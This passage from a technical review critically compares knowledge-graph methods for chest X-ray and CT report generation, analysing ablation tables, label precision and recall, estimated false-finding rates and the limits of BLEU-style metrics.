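Attributes account for a fifth of TP, so a correct finding with the wrong size or side loses some credit. MIRQI precision reflects false findings more directly than BLEU does, but it differs from label precision because correctly stating that a finding is absent also raises it.

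One generator's decoder uses attention over image regions, and the other's uses attention over graph nodes. The graph version raised MIRQI precision from 0.472 to 0.490 and recall from 0.470 to 0.483. If the whole gain in precision came from asserted findings, the share of those findings that were correct would have risen by about two percentage points. Because recall also rose, the graph version did not gain precision simply by reporting less. BLEU-4 rose from 0.143 to 0.147, and BLEU-1 fell slightly.

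The choice of baseline affects the size of the gain. A simpler generator without the two-level decoder had a MIRQI precision of 0.479, higher than the more complex baseline, so the graph's advantage over the best system without a graph is 0.011. All these scores are averages over five splits of 2,902 examinations. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between splits, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.011 or 0.018 is larger than chance.

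Classification improved by a similar amount, with the mean AUC over the 20 categories rising from 0.778 to 0.792. AUC rose for 14 categories and fell slightly for six. Enlarged heart rose from 0.866 to 0.913 and pneumothorax from 0.824 to 0.843, while bone fracture fell from 0.695 to 0.671. If the classifier's scores followed normal curves with equal spread in patients with and without a finding, a threshold that catches 80% of true cases would wrongly flag about 40% of the other patients at an AUC of 0.778 and about 38% at 0.792. A generator using this classifier would therefore still have many opportunities to report a false finding.

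Zhang and colleagues attribute the classification gain solely to the graph, which seems too strong because the graph version also has a separate attention map for each finding and an extra loss that trains each node to recognise its finding. A fair test of the links would keep the 20 nodes and remove or scramble the links, and the paper doesn't include one.

One of the paper's examples shows both a false finding and a weakness in the metric. The radiologist describes pneumonia in the right lung, a heart size at the "upper limits of normal" and no pleural effusion. The graph model's report describes an enlarged heart and disease at the base of both lungs, and states twice that there is "a small right pleural effusion". MIRQI's extraction program marked the radiologist's phrase about the heart as a positive finding, so the generated "cardiomegaly" (enlarged heart) counts as correct.

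Ignoring attributes, the generated report then matches two of its three asserted findings. With one matching denial (pneumothorax) and one missed finding (pneumonia), its MIRQI precision is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.63. If the heart counted as a false finding, the precision would be about 0.37. Such extraction errors affect the baseline too, so they don't necessarily favour the graph, but an error of this size on one report makes an average difference of 0.018 harder to trust.

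In the same examples, the model often adds negative findings that the radiologist didn't write. Zhang and colleagues regard these as harmless, but that is true only when they are correct, since "no acute bony abnormality" is also a claim about the image.

### Why the graph can't forbid a sentence

Nothing in these generators checks a sentence against the graph. The node vectors are one of the inputs from which the decoder computes a score *s* for every word in its vocabulary, and the last step turns the scores into probabilities:

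P(word *i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σₘ exp(*sₘ*)

Changing the node vectors can only raise or lower the words' scores, and because an exponential is never zero, every word keeps some probability whatever the graph contains. Suppose the generator has written "there is" and the next word is either "a", with a probability of 60%, or "no", with 40%, followed by "pleural effusion". If the node vectors raise the score of "no" by one unit relative to "a", the odds of "no" rise by a factor of 2.7 and its probability becomes 64%, so "there is no pleural effusion" becomes the more likely sentence. If they raise the score of "a" by one unit instead, its probability rises to about 80%.

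The training data determine whether one finding raises or lowers the probability of another. Linked findings share information, so an enlarged heart on the image could raise the probability of an effusion, which would be reasonable for many patients. The example above fits this pattern because the report includes both an enlarged heart and an invented effusion, but one case can't show that the links caused the error.

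The links encode which findings go together, and evidence about the particular patient enters through each node's attention map. If the map for effusion is poor, a link to a well-detected neighbour may improve the estimate on average, but it does so by making the report closer to a description of the typical patient.

### The same graph with 100 retrieved reports

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring and Distilling Posterior and Prior Knowledge for Radiology Report Generation*, combined Zhang and colleagues' kind of graph with past reports in a system called PPKED. It first uses attention between the image regions and a list of 20 topics, the same categories as the graph's nodes, to emphasise regions that may be abnormal. It then finds the 100 training images most similar to the new one and turns each of their reports into a single vector. The emphasised regions serve as queries to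 both the graph and the retrieved reports, which gives three sets of vectors: *I* for the image, *G* for the graph and *R* for the reports. For each word, the decoder uses attention over the sum

*I* + λ₁*G* + λ₂*R*

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1 that the system computes anew at each step.

The ablation on IU X-ray adds the components to a simple base generator:

| Components | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
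|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.133 | 0.261 |
| Base + graph | 0.136 | 0.288 |
| Base + retrieved reports | 0.146 | 0.296 |
| Base + graph + retrieved reports | 0.149 | 0.304 |
| All the above + topic-guided image regions | 0.150 | 0.311 |
| The same with a newer type of decoder | 0.165 | 0.337 |
| Full PPKED, with λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.168 | 0.351 |

The graph alone raises BLEU-4 by 0.003, the retrieved reports by 0.013, and replacing the decoder by 0.015. The graph's gain on CIDEr is larger, at 0.027, which might mean it helps with rarer phrases. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps more because radiologists describe normal regions in similar sentences, which past reports supply. That explanation is plausible, but it also means much of the BLEU gain could come from better copying of normal sentences.

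They give no clinical score for the reports, so the ablation does not show whether either component reduces false findings. In their separate classification test, the average AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.79 for Zhang and colleagues' graph and 0.78 without a graph.

PPKED's learned weight on the graph, λ₁, averages 0.81 in sentences about abnormal findings and 0.27 in normal sentences. The weight on the retrieved reports varies less, from 0.63 to 0.44. PPKED therefore uses the graph mostly when it writes about disease, as its designers intended. However, these averages don't separate true abnormal sentences from false ones, so PPKED may also weight the graph heavily when it invents a finding such as an effusion.

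The value 0.81 is also not the share of medical knowledge in a sentence, because the graph's node vectors already contain image features, and the vectors' effect depends on their length as well as on λ₁. The division into normal and abnormal sentences is crude. Liu and colleagues count a sentence as normal if it contains "no", "normal", "clear" or "stable", so "stable cardiomegaly" would count as normal.

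PPKED's paper does include a good example of the problem the method is meant to solve. For a patient with clear lungs and a curved spine, the baseline generator reports a "moderate right sided pneumothorax with tip in the right atrium". This combines a collapsed lung with wording normally used for a catheter, and the same report later states that there is no pneumothorax. PPKED's report mentions the curved spine and correctly states that there is no pneumothorax. But the paper shows only a few such cases, and the researchers selected them.

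### A symptom graph from doctors, and nodes from text mining

KiUT connects its graph to the last stage of writing. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *KiUT*, drew a graph of symptoms under the guidance of doctors, with links based on location, characteristics and correlation. An existing X-ray classifier estimates the probability *pᵢ* of each symptom, and the node's starting vector is

node*ᵢ* = *pᵢ* × word vector*ᵢ*

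A symptom with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes half its full vector. After the nodes exchange information over the links, the decoder uses attention over the nodes, together with the image features and the words it has already written.

On MIMIC-CXR, adding the graph to a version that already had the other components raised BLEU-4 from 0.101 to 0.113, a larger gain than in PPKED. But the version without the graph also lacks the probabilities from a second, pretrained classifier, and a plain list of those probabilities might have helped as much as the graph. The complete system had a label precision of 0.371, compared with 0.352 for the best earlier system with a published figure. Huang and colleagues don't report label precision for the version without the graph, so it is unknown how much the graph contributed to that gain.

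In *Prior Knowledge Enhances Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) instead used text mining to extend Zhang and colleagues' graph. They searched the IU X-ray reports for terms from RadLex, a standard radiology vocabulary, added the ten most frequent terms that the graph lacked, and linked concepts that often occur in the same report. Two of the new nodes are "chest pain" and "shortness of breath", which an X-ray can't show. Each still gets an attention map over the image, so the system can learn to associate a visual pattern with chest pain, but a sentence reporting the symptom on that basis would be a guess.

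Their paper is unusual in measuring how much its results vary. They resampled the training data 15 times, retrained the model each time and obtained a BLEU-4 of 0.158, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.005. In their ablation, graphs of 20, 40 and 60 nodes scored 0.155, 0.164 and 0.152. Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones lowered the score from 0.158 to 0.151, a bigger change than removing the ten mined nodes. PPKED's graph added 0.003 on the same collection of reports, which is smaller than this 0.005 margin. The comparison is rough because the systems and test sets differ, but single-run differences of this size aren't good evidence of improvement.

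Wang and colleagues also break down BLEU by disease. BLEU-4 was 0.16 for patients labelled "normal", but only 0.05 for those with an enlarged heart and 0.06 for those with an effusion, so a small rise in the overall average could come entirely from reports on healthy patients. Wang and colleagues believe that Zhang and colleagues' hand-made graph gives high precision but misses findings. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't measure the precision or recall of the reports.

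### A graph that exists only during training

In a more recent method, *Graph-Supervised Hierarchical Clinical Alignment for Radiology Report Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the graph to organise the training signal, then remove it before the generator writes anything. In the ordinary training loss, descriptions of an effusion and a pacemaker contribute to the same total. Li, Chen and colleagues want the model to learn separately which part of the image goes with each finding.

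Their graph has 14 nodes, one for each CheXpert category, and links categories that affect the same region, such as the lung, pleura or heart. Each node's vector starts as the language model's representation of the category's name. Three graph layers mix the vectors of linked nodes. Each node then serves as a query to the image and, separately, to the radiologist's report. For effusion, this gives one vector that summarises the image content related to effusion and another that summarises the related text.

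The first training objective matches these vectors within a batch of *B* examinations. For a given finding, the image vector *vᵢ* of examination *i* should resemble the text vector *tᵢ* of the same examination more than the text vector of any other:

*pᵢⱼ* = exp(sim(*vᵢ*, *tⱼ*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*vᵢ*, *tₖ*)/τ)

loss = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ log *pᵢᵢ*

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones. If two patients both have an effusion, this loss on its own pushes the first patient's image away from the second patient's correct description of an effusion.

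A second objective uses a softer target. Each examination in the batch gets one point if it and examination *i* both have the finding, and *i* gets one extra point. A softmax then converts the points into target probabilities. If *i* and one other examination in a batch of four have an effusion, the points are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the targets are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

If examination *i* has no effusion, the points are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the other three examinations get equal targets of about 0.17 whether or not they show an effusion. The objective therefore groups patients who share a disease but not those who share its absence. That may limit how well it reduces false findings, because the model has to recognise when an effusion is absent.

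A third objective applies the same targets within the images and within the reports, and a separate set of objectives matches whole images to whole reports without the graph. After training, Li, Chen and colleagues discard the graph and all the matching components, leaving an ordinary generator with different weights. This graph is therefore even less able than the earlier ones to prevent the generator from writing a particular sentence.

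The complete method scored better than the same generator without the matching objectives. BLEU-4 rose from 0.126 to 0.143, and AUC rose for all 14 categories, though many values remained close to chance. AUC rose from 0.545 to 0.551 for pneumothorax and from 0.523 to 0.572 for pneumonia. The paper reports a GREEN score of 0.323, the best among the systems compared, but does not give GREEN's separate count of false findings.

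### Clinical links and random links

Li, Chen and colleagues also ran the control that the older papers lack, keeping the 14 disease nodes but replacing the clinical links with random ones or linking every node to every other. They also tried a graph with 25 diseases. The first two rows of the table come from their component ablation and use no graph. Lower scores are better on RadCliQ, a composite measure of report quality.

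| Training setup | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching objectives | 0.126 | not given | 1.221 |
| Matching of whole images and reports only | 0.135 | not given | 1.177 |
| 14 nodes, random links | 0.137 | 0.198 | 1.167 |
| 14 nodes, all linked | 0.139 | 0.201 | 1.158 |
| 14 nodes, clinical links | 0.143 | 0.206 | 1.145 |
| 25 nodes, clinical links | 0.144 | 0.209 | 1.138 |

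The order is the same for all three scores and is what one would expect if the medical content of the links mattered. The differences are small, though. RadGraph F1 is 0.008 higher with clinical links than with random ones, and random links retain about 70% of the total 0.076 improvement in RadCliQ over the plain generator. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on medically correct links.

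The contribution of having one feature per disease is harder to determine. Matching whole images to whole reports accounts for 0.044 of the improvement in RadCliQ without any disease nodes. Adding the nodes with random links gives another 0.010, and replacing the random links with clinical ones gives another 0.022. The links therefore appear to contribute more than the separate features, but random links could do harm by mixing the features of unrelated diseases. If they do, the nodes contribute more than 0.010. The controls don't include a version with 14 nodes and no links, which would settle this.

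Li and colleagues report one value for each graph, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. The clinical graph's BLEU-4 of 0.143 comes from a setting that gives the disease objectives twice the weight of the whole-report objectives. With six other combinations of weights, the same graph scored between 0.137 and 0.139, the range of the random and fully linked graphs. Changing a training weight therefore moved this score as much as changing the medical content of the links, which is a reason for caution. They published only word-overlap scores for those settings, so it isn't clear whether RadGraph F1 varied in the same way.

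Repeated runs can detect effects of this size. *KAT-GNN* (2025), which predicts patients' risks from hospital records and writes no reports, compared links from a medical ontology (a structured vocabulary of diseases and their relations) with the same number of random links. In its diagnosis graph, AUC was 0.765 with the medical links and 0.759 with the random ones. The paper gives a spread for each value and marks the difference as statistically significant. So medical links can carry real information, but here they raised AUC by only about 0.006.

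The strongest result in favour of the links comes from chest CT, where they have a different meaning. *CT-GRAPH* (Kalisch, Hörst and colleagues, 2025) makes each node a body part that a segmentation program outlines in the scan. A lobe of the lung is linked to the lungs, and the lungs to the whole scan. On 1,505 test scans, label precision was 0.343 without a graph, 0.328 with random links and 0.396 with the anatomical ones. Recall was 0.201, 0.172 and 0.248 respectively, so the anatomical graph improved precision without making the generator report less.

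This difference is much larger than in the X-ray study, and random links were worse than no graph. The random version also lacked the intermediate nodes for whole organs, so the links were not the only difference. The gain also depended on the image encoder. Kalisch and colleagues used the encoder with the best final score for the main comparison. With another encoder, the graph raised F1 by only 0.015.

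Links between a lobe and its lung also describe how regions of the image fit together, whereas links between effusion and pneumothorax describe which diseases share a location. The anatomical links would plausibly help a generator use the scan, and the result may not carry over to graphs of diseases. Even with the anatomical links, precision averaged 0.396 over 18 types of abnormality, meaning that on average about 60% of the abnormalities the generator asserted were missing from the reference.

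## Larger graphs, and graphs selected for each image

A graph of 14 to 20 findings can't represent the difference between a small left effusion and a large right one, or between a feeding tube and a central venous catheter. In *Knowledge Matters*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argued that 20 entities are too few for writing reports, and many later graphs are much larger. In *R2GenKG*, Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) list earlier graphs with 137, 200 and 276 entities alongside their own, which has 2,477.

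Giving every variant of a finding its own node isn't practical, because three positions (left, right, both) and three sizes already turn "effusion" into nine nodes. Larger graphs therefore usually store the words separately and join them with named relations, as RadGraph does for single reports. A triple is two entities and the relation between them, such as "effusion, located at, pleural".

More nodes also give a generator more chances to report something false. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that each node irrelevant to a patient has a 1% chance of adding a false finding to the report. A graph of 20 nodes then adds about one false finding to every five reports, and a graph of 300 adds about three to each report. Real systems are more complicated, but the example shows why many of them select a small part of the graph for each image.

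### General knowledge, and knowledge from similar patients

Yang and colleagues used triples from RadGraph in two ways. Their "general knowledge" comes from the 500 reports that radiologists annotated by hand. With the rarer entities removed, it has 239 entities and 1,508 triples, and the system uses the same ones for every patient. Their "specific knowledge" comes from the much larger set of reports that a program annotated. It has 7,093 entities and 67,722 triples, and the system selects a few triples for each image.

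To select triples for a new X-ray, the system first uses a classifier to estimate how likely each of 14 labels is. It then finds the ten training images with the most similar estimates, extracts the medical terms from their reports, and looks up triples that contain those terms. For example, "pneumothorax" and "effusion" return "pneumothorax, suggestive of, bleeding" and "effusion, located at, bilateral". The system joins the triples into one long sentence, which a language model turns into vectors.

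The lookup uses only the terms, without marking them as present or absent, so a report that rules out a pneumothorax retrieves the same triples as one that describes it. Reports on healthy patients routinely rule out pneumothorax, so the generator will often receive facts about it for patients who don't have one.

The general knowledge reaches the generator through attention. Image features act as queries, and the weight of entity *i* is proportional to

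exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d* + *bᵢ*)

The added term *bᵢ* summarises the entity's relations. It doesn't depend on the image, so it acts rather like a base rate, raising or lowering the entity's weight for all patients.

On MIMIC-CXR, the full system had a label precision of 0.458 and a recall of 0.348. Precision was 0.451 without the general knowledge and 0.433 without the specific knowledge. It was lowest, at 0.413, when Yang and colleagues kept both sources but replaced the relation term with ordinary attention. They suggest that an incomplete graph can bias the model. They give no label scores for a version without any added knowledge, so the total effect of that knowledge on precision is unknown.

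Precision also doesn't settle whether false findings became fewer, because a system that reports more findings can have a higher precision and still make more false claims. The number of false findings for every finding in the reference follows from the two published scores:

FP / (TP + FN) = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For Yang and colleagues' system, the formula gives about 43 false findings per 100 reference findings without the specific knowledge and 41 with it. The formula is exact only if a paper pools its counts over all reports and findings. The published F1 of 0.371 is lower than the 0.396 calculated from precision and recall, so the published scores are probably averages, which would make these figures approximate.

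One of the paper's examples shows that the added knowledge can't supply a condition's severity or its change over time. The radiologist describes moderate effusions and "moderate to severe" oedema. The system's report correctly mentions both conditions, while the version without added knowledge finds only a small effusion on the left and no convincing oedema. But the system calls the effusions small and the oedema mild, and adds that the oedema is "worse in the interval", although it had no earlier X-ray of this patient.

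### DCL and KARGEN

DCL (2023) combines a fixed graph with triples retrieved for the current image. Wang and colleagues' comparison of graphs lists 28 starting nodes, for diseases, organs and a root that represents the whole, plus a variable number of added nodes that use RadGraph's three relations. The graph can therefore be more detailed for some patients than for others. DCL also trains the features of each X-ray to match those of its own report.

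KARGEN (2024) connects a disease graph to a frozen large language model, so training changes only the parts that feed information into it. *MAC-RRG* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as making better use of the knowledge of chest disease already in the model. That knowledge could help the model word a correct finding precisely, but it could also help it write a convincing sentence about a finding the patient doesn't have. *CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026) lists a BLEU-4 of 0.140 for KARGEN on MIMIC-CXR but no label precision, so its comparison doesn't show which effect is larger.

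### R2GenKG and its graph of 2,477 entities

R2GenKG, published in August 2025, builds its graph automatically from the reports in CheXpert Plus. It uses the ReXKG method, which Zhang, Acosta and colleagues developed to compare collections of reports. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o marks the entities and relations in a sample of reports, and two smaller models trained on these examples process the rest. The system then merges entities with similar meanings. The resulting graph has 37,424 triples and 2,477 entities, such as anatomy, disorders and devices. Each entity has a definition and a list of synonyms.

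The graph also has a visual part. For each of the 14 CheXpert labels, the system collects the image patches that contributed most to a classifier's decision, 6,943 in total. These patches give the generator examples of what a disease looks like, which a triple can't do.

A language model turns each entity's name, definition and synonyms into a starting vector. A graph network with separate weights for each type of relation then updates the vectors:

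*hᵢ*ₙₑₓₜ = σ(*W*₀*hᵢ* + Σᵣ Σⱼ *Wᵣhⱼ* / *cᵢᵣ*)

Here *j* runs over the entities joined to *i* by relation *r*, *cᵢᵣ* is typically their number, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each relation has its own matrix *Wᵣ*, so "located at" links can pass on different information from "suggestive of" links, whereas the older graphs treated all links alike. A network without this distinction had a BLEU-4 of 0.102, compared with 0.106 for the network with it.

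Wang and colleagues rank the relations by how often they occur in the reports, keep the most common ones, and build several subgraphs of different sizes. They then combine information across the subgraphs and pass the output for only about 300 of the 2,477 entities to the generator. The selection is the same for every patient and favours common findings, although a generator has the fewest examples of rare findings and might need the most help with them.

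The system combines image features with the entities through cross-attention, which is attention between two kinds of input. Each set acts as queries to the other. The language model Llama 2 receives the results together with the original image features and the disease patches. Like the fixed-graph systems, this system does not check the finished sentences against the graph.

The ablation on CheXpert Plus reports label precision and recall. The values in the last column come from the formula above and are approximate, because the precision and recall scores also appear to be averages.

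| Components | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.315 | 0.224 | 49 |
| Disease patches only | 0.330 | 0.251 | 51 |
| Graph network only | 0.346 | 0.273 | 52 |
| Graph network and combined sizes | 0.334 | 0.273 | 54 |
| Full R2GenKG | 0.338 | 0.275 | 54 |

The graph network raised precision by 0.031 and recall by 0.049, so a larger share of the reported positive findings was correct and the reports were more complete. But the number of false findings probably did not fall, because the reports contained more positive findings overall. The full system, which adds other components, had lower precision than the graph network alone.

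The paper reports the same scores, to three decimals, for its base generator and for R2GenGPT, an earlier system without a graph. The match is expected if R2GenGPT is the base, but the scores may come from an earlier benchmark rather than a new training run. If so, differences in training could account for part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of entities:

| Entities | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
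|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| 200 | 0.104 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| 300 | 0.106 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.109 |
| 500 | 0.101 | 0.148 | 0.125 |

Wang, Qiao and colleagues conclude that 300 entities is the best number and suggest that adding more brings in redundant or noisy information. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. All three scores in the table measure word overlap (METEOR also gives credit for synonyms), and CIDEr is as high at 500 entities as at 300. The drop in BLEU-4 from 0.106 to 0.100 is about the size of the 0.005 margin that Wang, Tang and colleagues found by retraining their system on resampled IU X-ray data. Wang, Qiao and colleagues don't report label precision for the different graph sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger graphs lead to more false findings.

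### Searching a graph with an image in GraphRAG-Rad

*GraphRAG-Rad* (Safari, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses PrimeKG, a far larger graph that was not built for radiology. PrimeKG combines 20 biomedical resources and has 129,375 nodes and about four million edges, covering diseases, proteins, drugs and symptoms. Only a tiny part of the graph can be relevant to one scan, so the system has to search for that part, but it has no text to search with because the report hasn't been written yet.

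GraphRAG-Rad turns the image itself into the query. A language model trained on medical papers gives every node a vector based on its name. An image encoder turns a slice from a chest CT scan into a vector *q* of the same length. During training, a program finds the medical terms in the radiologist's report and matches them to PrimeKG nodes. The system combines these into a target vector *t*, and the training loss moves the image vector towards it:

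loss = 1 − *q*·*t* / (|*q*| |*t*|)

For a new scan, the system selects the 20 nodes whose vectors are most similar to *q*, along with all the PrimeKG edges between them. A graph network updates the node vectors, and the image regions then attend to them.

The next component traces a "reasoning path". It starts with a summary of the image, uses attention to read from the 20 nodes, updates the summary with the result, and repeats this for a few steps. The node with the highest attention weight at each step becomes part of the path. In the paper's main example the path is "ground-glass opacity", "viral pneumonia", "COVID-19" (a ground-glass opacity is a hazy area in the lung). Finally, a gate mixes the image features *v* with the final state *s* of the reasoning component:

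*z* = λ*v* + (1 − λ)*s*

The gate computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each image.

At every step the component can attend to any of the 20 nodes, even one that PrimeKG doesn't connect to the previous node. The order of the path therefore shows where attention was highest and doesn't prove that one conclusion led to the next, even though the path looks like a chain of medical deductions. Safari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of whether the retrieved nodes or the paths are correct. They also note that a single query vector may work poorly for patients with several diseases.

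Even a path that follows real edges in the graph adds information that is not in the image. The scan can show a ground-glass opacity, but whether COVID-19 is the likely cause depends on how common the disease is among the patients being scanned. In COV-CTR, the dataset used for training and testing, 349 of the 728 images (48%) come from patients with COVID-19. Inferring COVID-19 from an opacity will therefore often be right on this dataset, but much less often in a hospital where few patients have the disease.

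The paper gives these results on 109 test images:

| Version | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.535 |
| Random graph nodes | 0.512 |
| Retrieved nodes without the reasoning component | 0.561 |
| Full GraphRAG-Rad | 0.625 |

The rise between the first and last rows is not enough to conclude, as Safari and colleagues do, that medical knowledge is "a decisive factor in mitigating clinical hallucinations", because BLEU-4 can be higher for a false sentence than for a correct one. Suppose the reference sentence is "there are ground glass opacities in both lungs with no pleural effusion". The sentence "ground glass opacities are seen in both lungs with no pleural effusion" means the same and has a BLEU-4 of 0.65. The sentence "there are ground glass opacities in both lungs with a pleural effusion" invents an effusion and has a BLEU-4 of 0.77. This 0.12 difference is larger than the 0.09 that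 separates GraphRAG-Rad from its image-only version.

The ablation suggests that the content of the retrieved nodes matters, since random nodes gave a lower score than no graph. The graph may also have improved the diagnosis. Reports on patients with and without COVID-19 probably differ in many sentences, so a system that recognises the disease more often would also match more words in the reference reports. Comparing the generated reports with the COVID-19 label that COV-CTR has for every image would have tested this directly, but the paper reports only text-similarity scores, on a small test set and without confidence intervals.

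Other systems in the paper's comparison reach similar scores with different methods. FVA-CD, which improves the alignment between images and text, has a BLEU-4 of 0.632, and R2Gen, which stores patterns from report text in a memory, has 0.528. Scores this high are unusual for report generation (the IU X-ray scores above were mostly below 0.2) and probably mean that the reports in COV-CTR are worded very similarly.

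### Searching a graph with a draft report

CliQ-RRG (October 2026) writes a draft before it uses its graph. An image encoder processes the current X-ray and any earlier ones. A classifier then marks each of 13 diseases as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, and a generator uses the image features and these labels to write the draft. The graph comes from about 5,000 medical documents, mostly abstracts on chest imaging, and has relations such as "manifestation of" and "coexists with".

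Each node *v* gets a relevance score that combines the draft *R* with the predicted labels:

score(*v*) = α × similarity(*R*, *v*) + (1 − α) × [label confidence ≥ τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the node's disease passes the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The system starts from the ten highest-scoring nodes, follows edges for up to two steps from each, and writes the paths it finds as text, for example "pleural effusion, manifestation of, costophrenic angle blunting" (the sharp lower corner of the lung looks rounded when fluid collects there). It adds this text to the draft, and a language model rewrites the combined text as yes-or-no questions with answers and a short summary.

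The search can easily repeat a mistake in the draft. If the draft and the classifier both report an effusion that isn't there, the graph returns accurate facts about effusions, which make the false finding look better supported. Such errors are probably common, because on average only 54% of the classifier's positive labels agree with the radiologist's report. The confidence threshold should remove some wrong labels, but Raghaw and colleagues don't report how many.

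Their ablation on MIMIC-CXR is still the most favourable result for a graph in this group of systems:

| Version | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier X-rays, no graph | 0.511 | 0.541 | 52 |
| No earlier X-rays, with graph | 0.563 | 0.592 | 46 |
| Earlier X-rays, no graph | 0.542 | 0.565 | 48 |
| Earlier X-rays, with graph | 0.601 | 0.621 | 41 |

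The graph raised precision by 0.052 without the earlier X-rays and by 0.059 with them, and recall rose as well. Unlike in R2GenKG, the estimated number of false findings also fell, by 11% and 14%. The published F1 values match the precision and recall, so the estimate is probably more reliable here. Raghaw and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs for the word-overlap scores, but no spread for precision.

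It isn't clear how the graph produced this improvement. In the paper's equations, the system adds the graph's text to the end of the draft, which can supply missing findings but not remove false ones. The published scores are for an ordinary narrative report, not the questions and answers, so a further step that the equations don't include must have rewritten the draft.

In one example, the paper credits the graph with adding the phrase "stable and unremarkable", which matches the radiologist's wording. CliQ-RRG also receives earlier X-rays, which could have shown that the heart was stable. But the graph has no information about this patient, so if the phrase came from the graph, it matched the radiologist's wording by chance.

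The controls suggest that poor retrieval can cancel the graph's benefit. Without the step that selects relevant starting nodes, F1 was 0.548, slightly below the 0.553 of the version with no graph. (The paper's text gives 0.591 for the same experiment, so one of the figures must be wrong.) F1 was 0.589 when the model followed edges for one step, 0.610 for two steps and 0.595 for three. Raghaw and colleagues attribute the decline at three steps to irrelevant anatomical associations. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation for R2GenKG, although the differences are again small.

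Raghaw and colleagues also asked a senior radiologist to compare 500 question-answer pairs with the radiologists' original reports. The radiologist classed 467 pairs as fully acceptable, 31 as clinically acceptable and two (0.4%) as hallucinated. The test didn't include a version without the graph, so it can't show that the graph reduced hallucinations. A pair can also be correct because it says a finding is absent.

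The radiologist found only two unsupported pairs (0.4%), which is hard to reconcile with the label precision of 0.601. The sample had balanced numbers of positive, negative and uncertain findings, so perhaps a third of the pairs asserted a finding. If 40% of those were missing from the reference, the radiologist should have found more than 60 unsupported pairs. The final questions and answers had a label F1 only slightly higher than the narrative report's (0.639 against 0.610), so a difference in accuracy between the two seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The radiologist may have applied a more lenient standard than the automatic labeller, or the labeller may have counted differences in wording as errors.

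MAC-RRG, a system that the R2GenKG group published in September 2026, also uses a draft report to search. It finds the anatomical terms and disorders in the draft and retrieves up to ten neighbours for each from a medical graph. A separate search adds short texts from a collection of medical questions and answers. On CheXpert Plus, precision rose from 0.315 to 0.340 with the graph alone and to 0.344 with the texts alone. Using both raised it to 0.359, but adding a module that merges the two sources lowered it to 0.350.

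The short texts were about as useful as the graph, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend much on storing knowledge as nodes and edges. Recall also rose, from 0.224 to about 0.27 in every version, so the estimated number of false findings barely changed, from 49 per 100 reference findings for the base generator to between 48 and 52 for the others. The results also depend on which training checkpoint (a saved state of the model) is used. Another checkpoint of the full system had a precision of 0.342 and a higher recall of 0.289.

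Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missed or wrongly described abnormalities in the draft can cause MAC-RRG to retrieve irrelevant knowledge. Even with a reasonable draft, it can retrieve facts that don't apply. When one patient's draft mentioned an enlarged heart and a small effusion, one of the retrieved texts described a possible foreign body in an airway.

The finished reports can improve in one respect and still contain new errors. In one example, the radiologist describes pockets of trapped pleural fluid. The base generator reports a small pneumothorax that has "decreased in size", whereas MAC-RRG reports an effusion and no pneumothorax. In another example, MAC-RRG adds surgical clips in the right armpit and thickened pleura at the top of both lungs, neither of which appears in the radiologist's report.

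### Label precision across systems

The table compares systems' label precision on MIMIC-CXR, using figures from Raghaw and colleagues and from *PromptMRG* (Jin, Che and colleagues, 2023). Fan and colleagues repeat the values for KiUT, DCL and PromptMRG when comparing those systems with their own retrieval system.

| System | Added information | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
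|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiUT | Symptom graph | 0.371 | 0.318 | 54 |
| Knowledge Matters | General and image-specific triples | 0.458 | 0.348 | 41 |
| DCL | Graph extended for each image | 0.471 | 0.352 | 40 |
| PromptMRG | Predicted disease labels, no graph | 0.501 | 0.509 | 51 |
| CliQ-RRG | Predicted labels, earlier X-rays and a graph | 0.601 | 0.621 | 41 |

PromptMRG has no graph of diseases, but its precision is higher than that of the three older graph systems. Its classifier uses similar past reports to help mark 18 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The system places these results before the report as special tokens, which the generator can refer to as it writes.

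Jin and colleagues designed it this way after a preliminary experiment in which a plain disease classifier had a higher F1 than most of the report generators they tested. This suggests that the generators were failing to use information available in the image. If so, giving the generator a classifier's findings may help more than giving it information about which diseases tend to occur together.

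Despite its advantage in precision, PromptMRG makes about a quarter more false claims than DCL by the rough estimate in the last column, because it has much higher recall and makes more claims overall. CliQ-RRG makes about as many false claims as DCL but mentions far more of the true findings. A hospital that mainly wanted to avoid false findings might rank these systems differently from one that mainly wanted to avoid missed ones.

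The numbers also come from different experiments, so the table can't show how much any of the graphs contributed. Yang and colleagues extracted findings with the rule-based CheXpert labeller and Jin and colleagues with CheXbert, so the same report could get different labels in the two studies. Even one system's labels can be scored under two standard protocols, which Tang, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe in *Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation*. In their comparison, Jin and colleagues mark systems that used larger images or divided the data differently. CliQ-RRG receives earlier X-rays, which raised its precision by 0.03 to 0.04 in its ablation. The systems also have different image encoders and generators.

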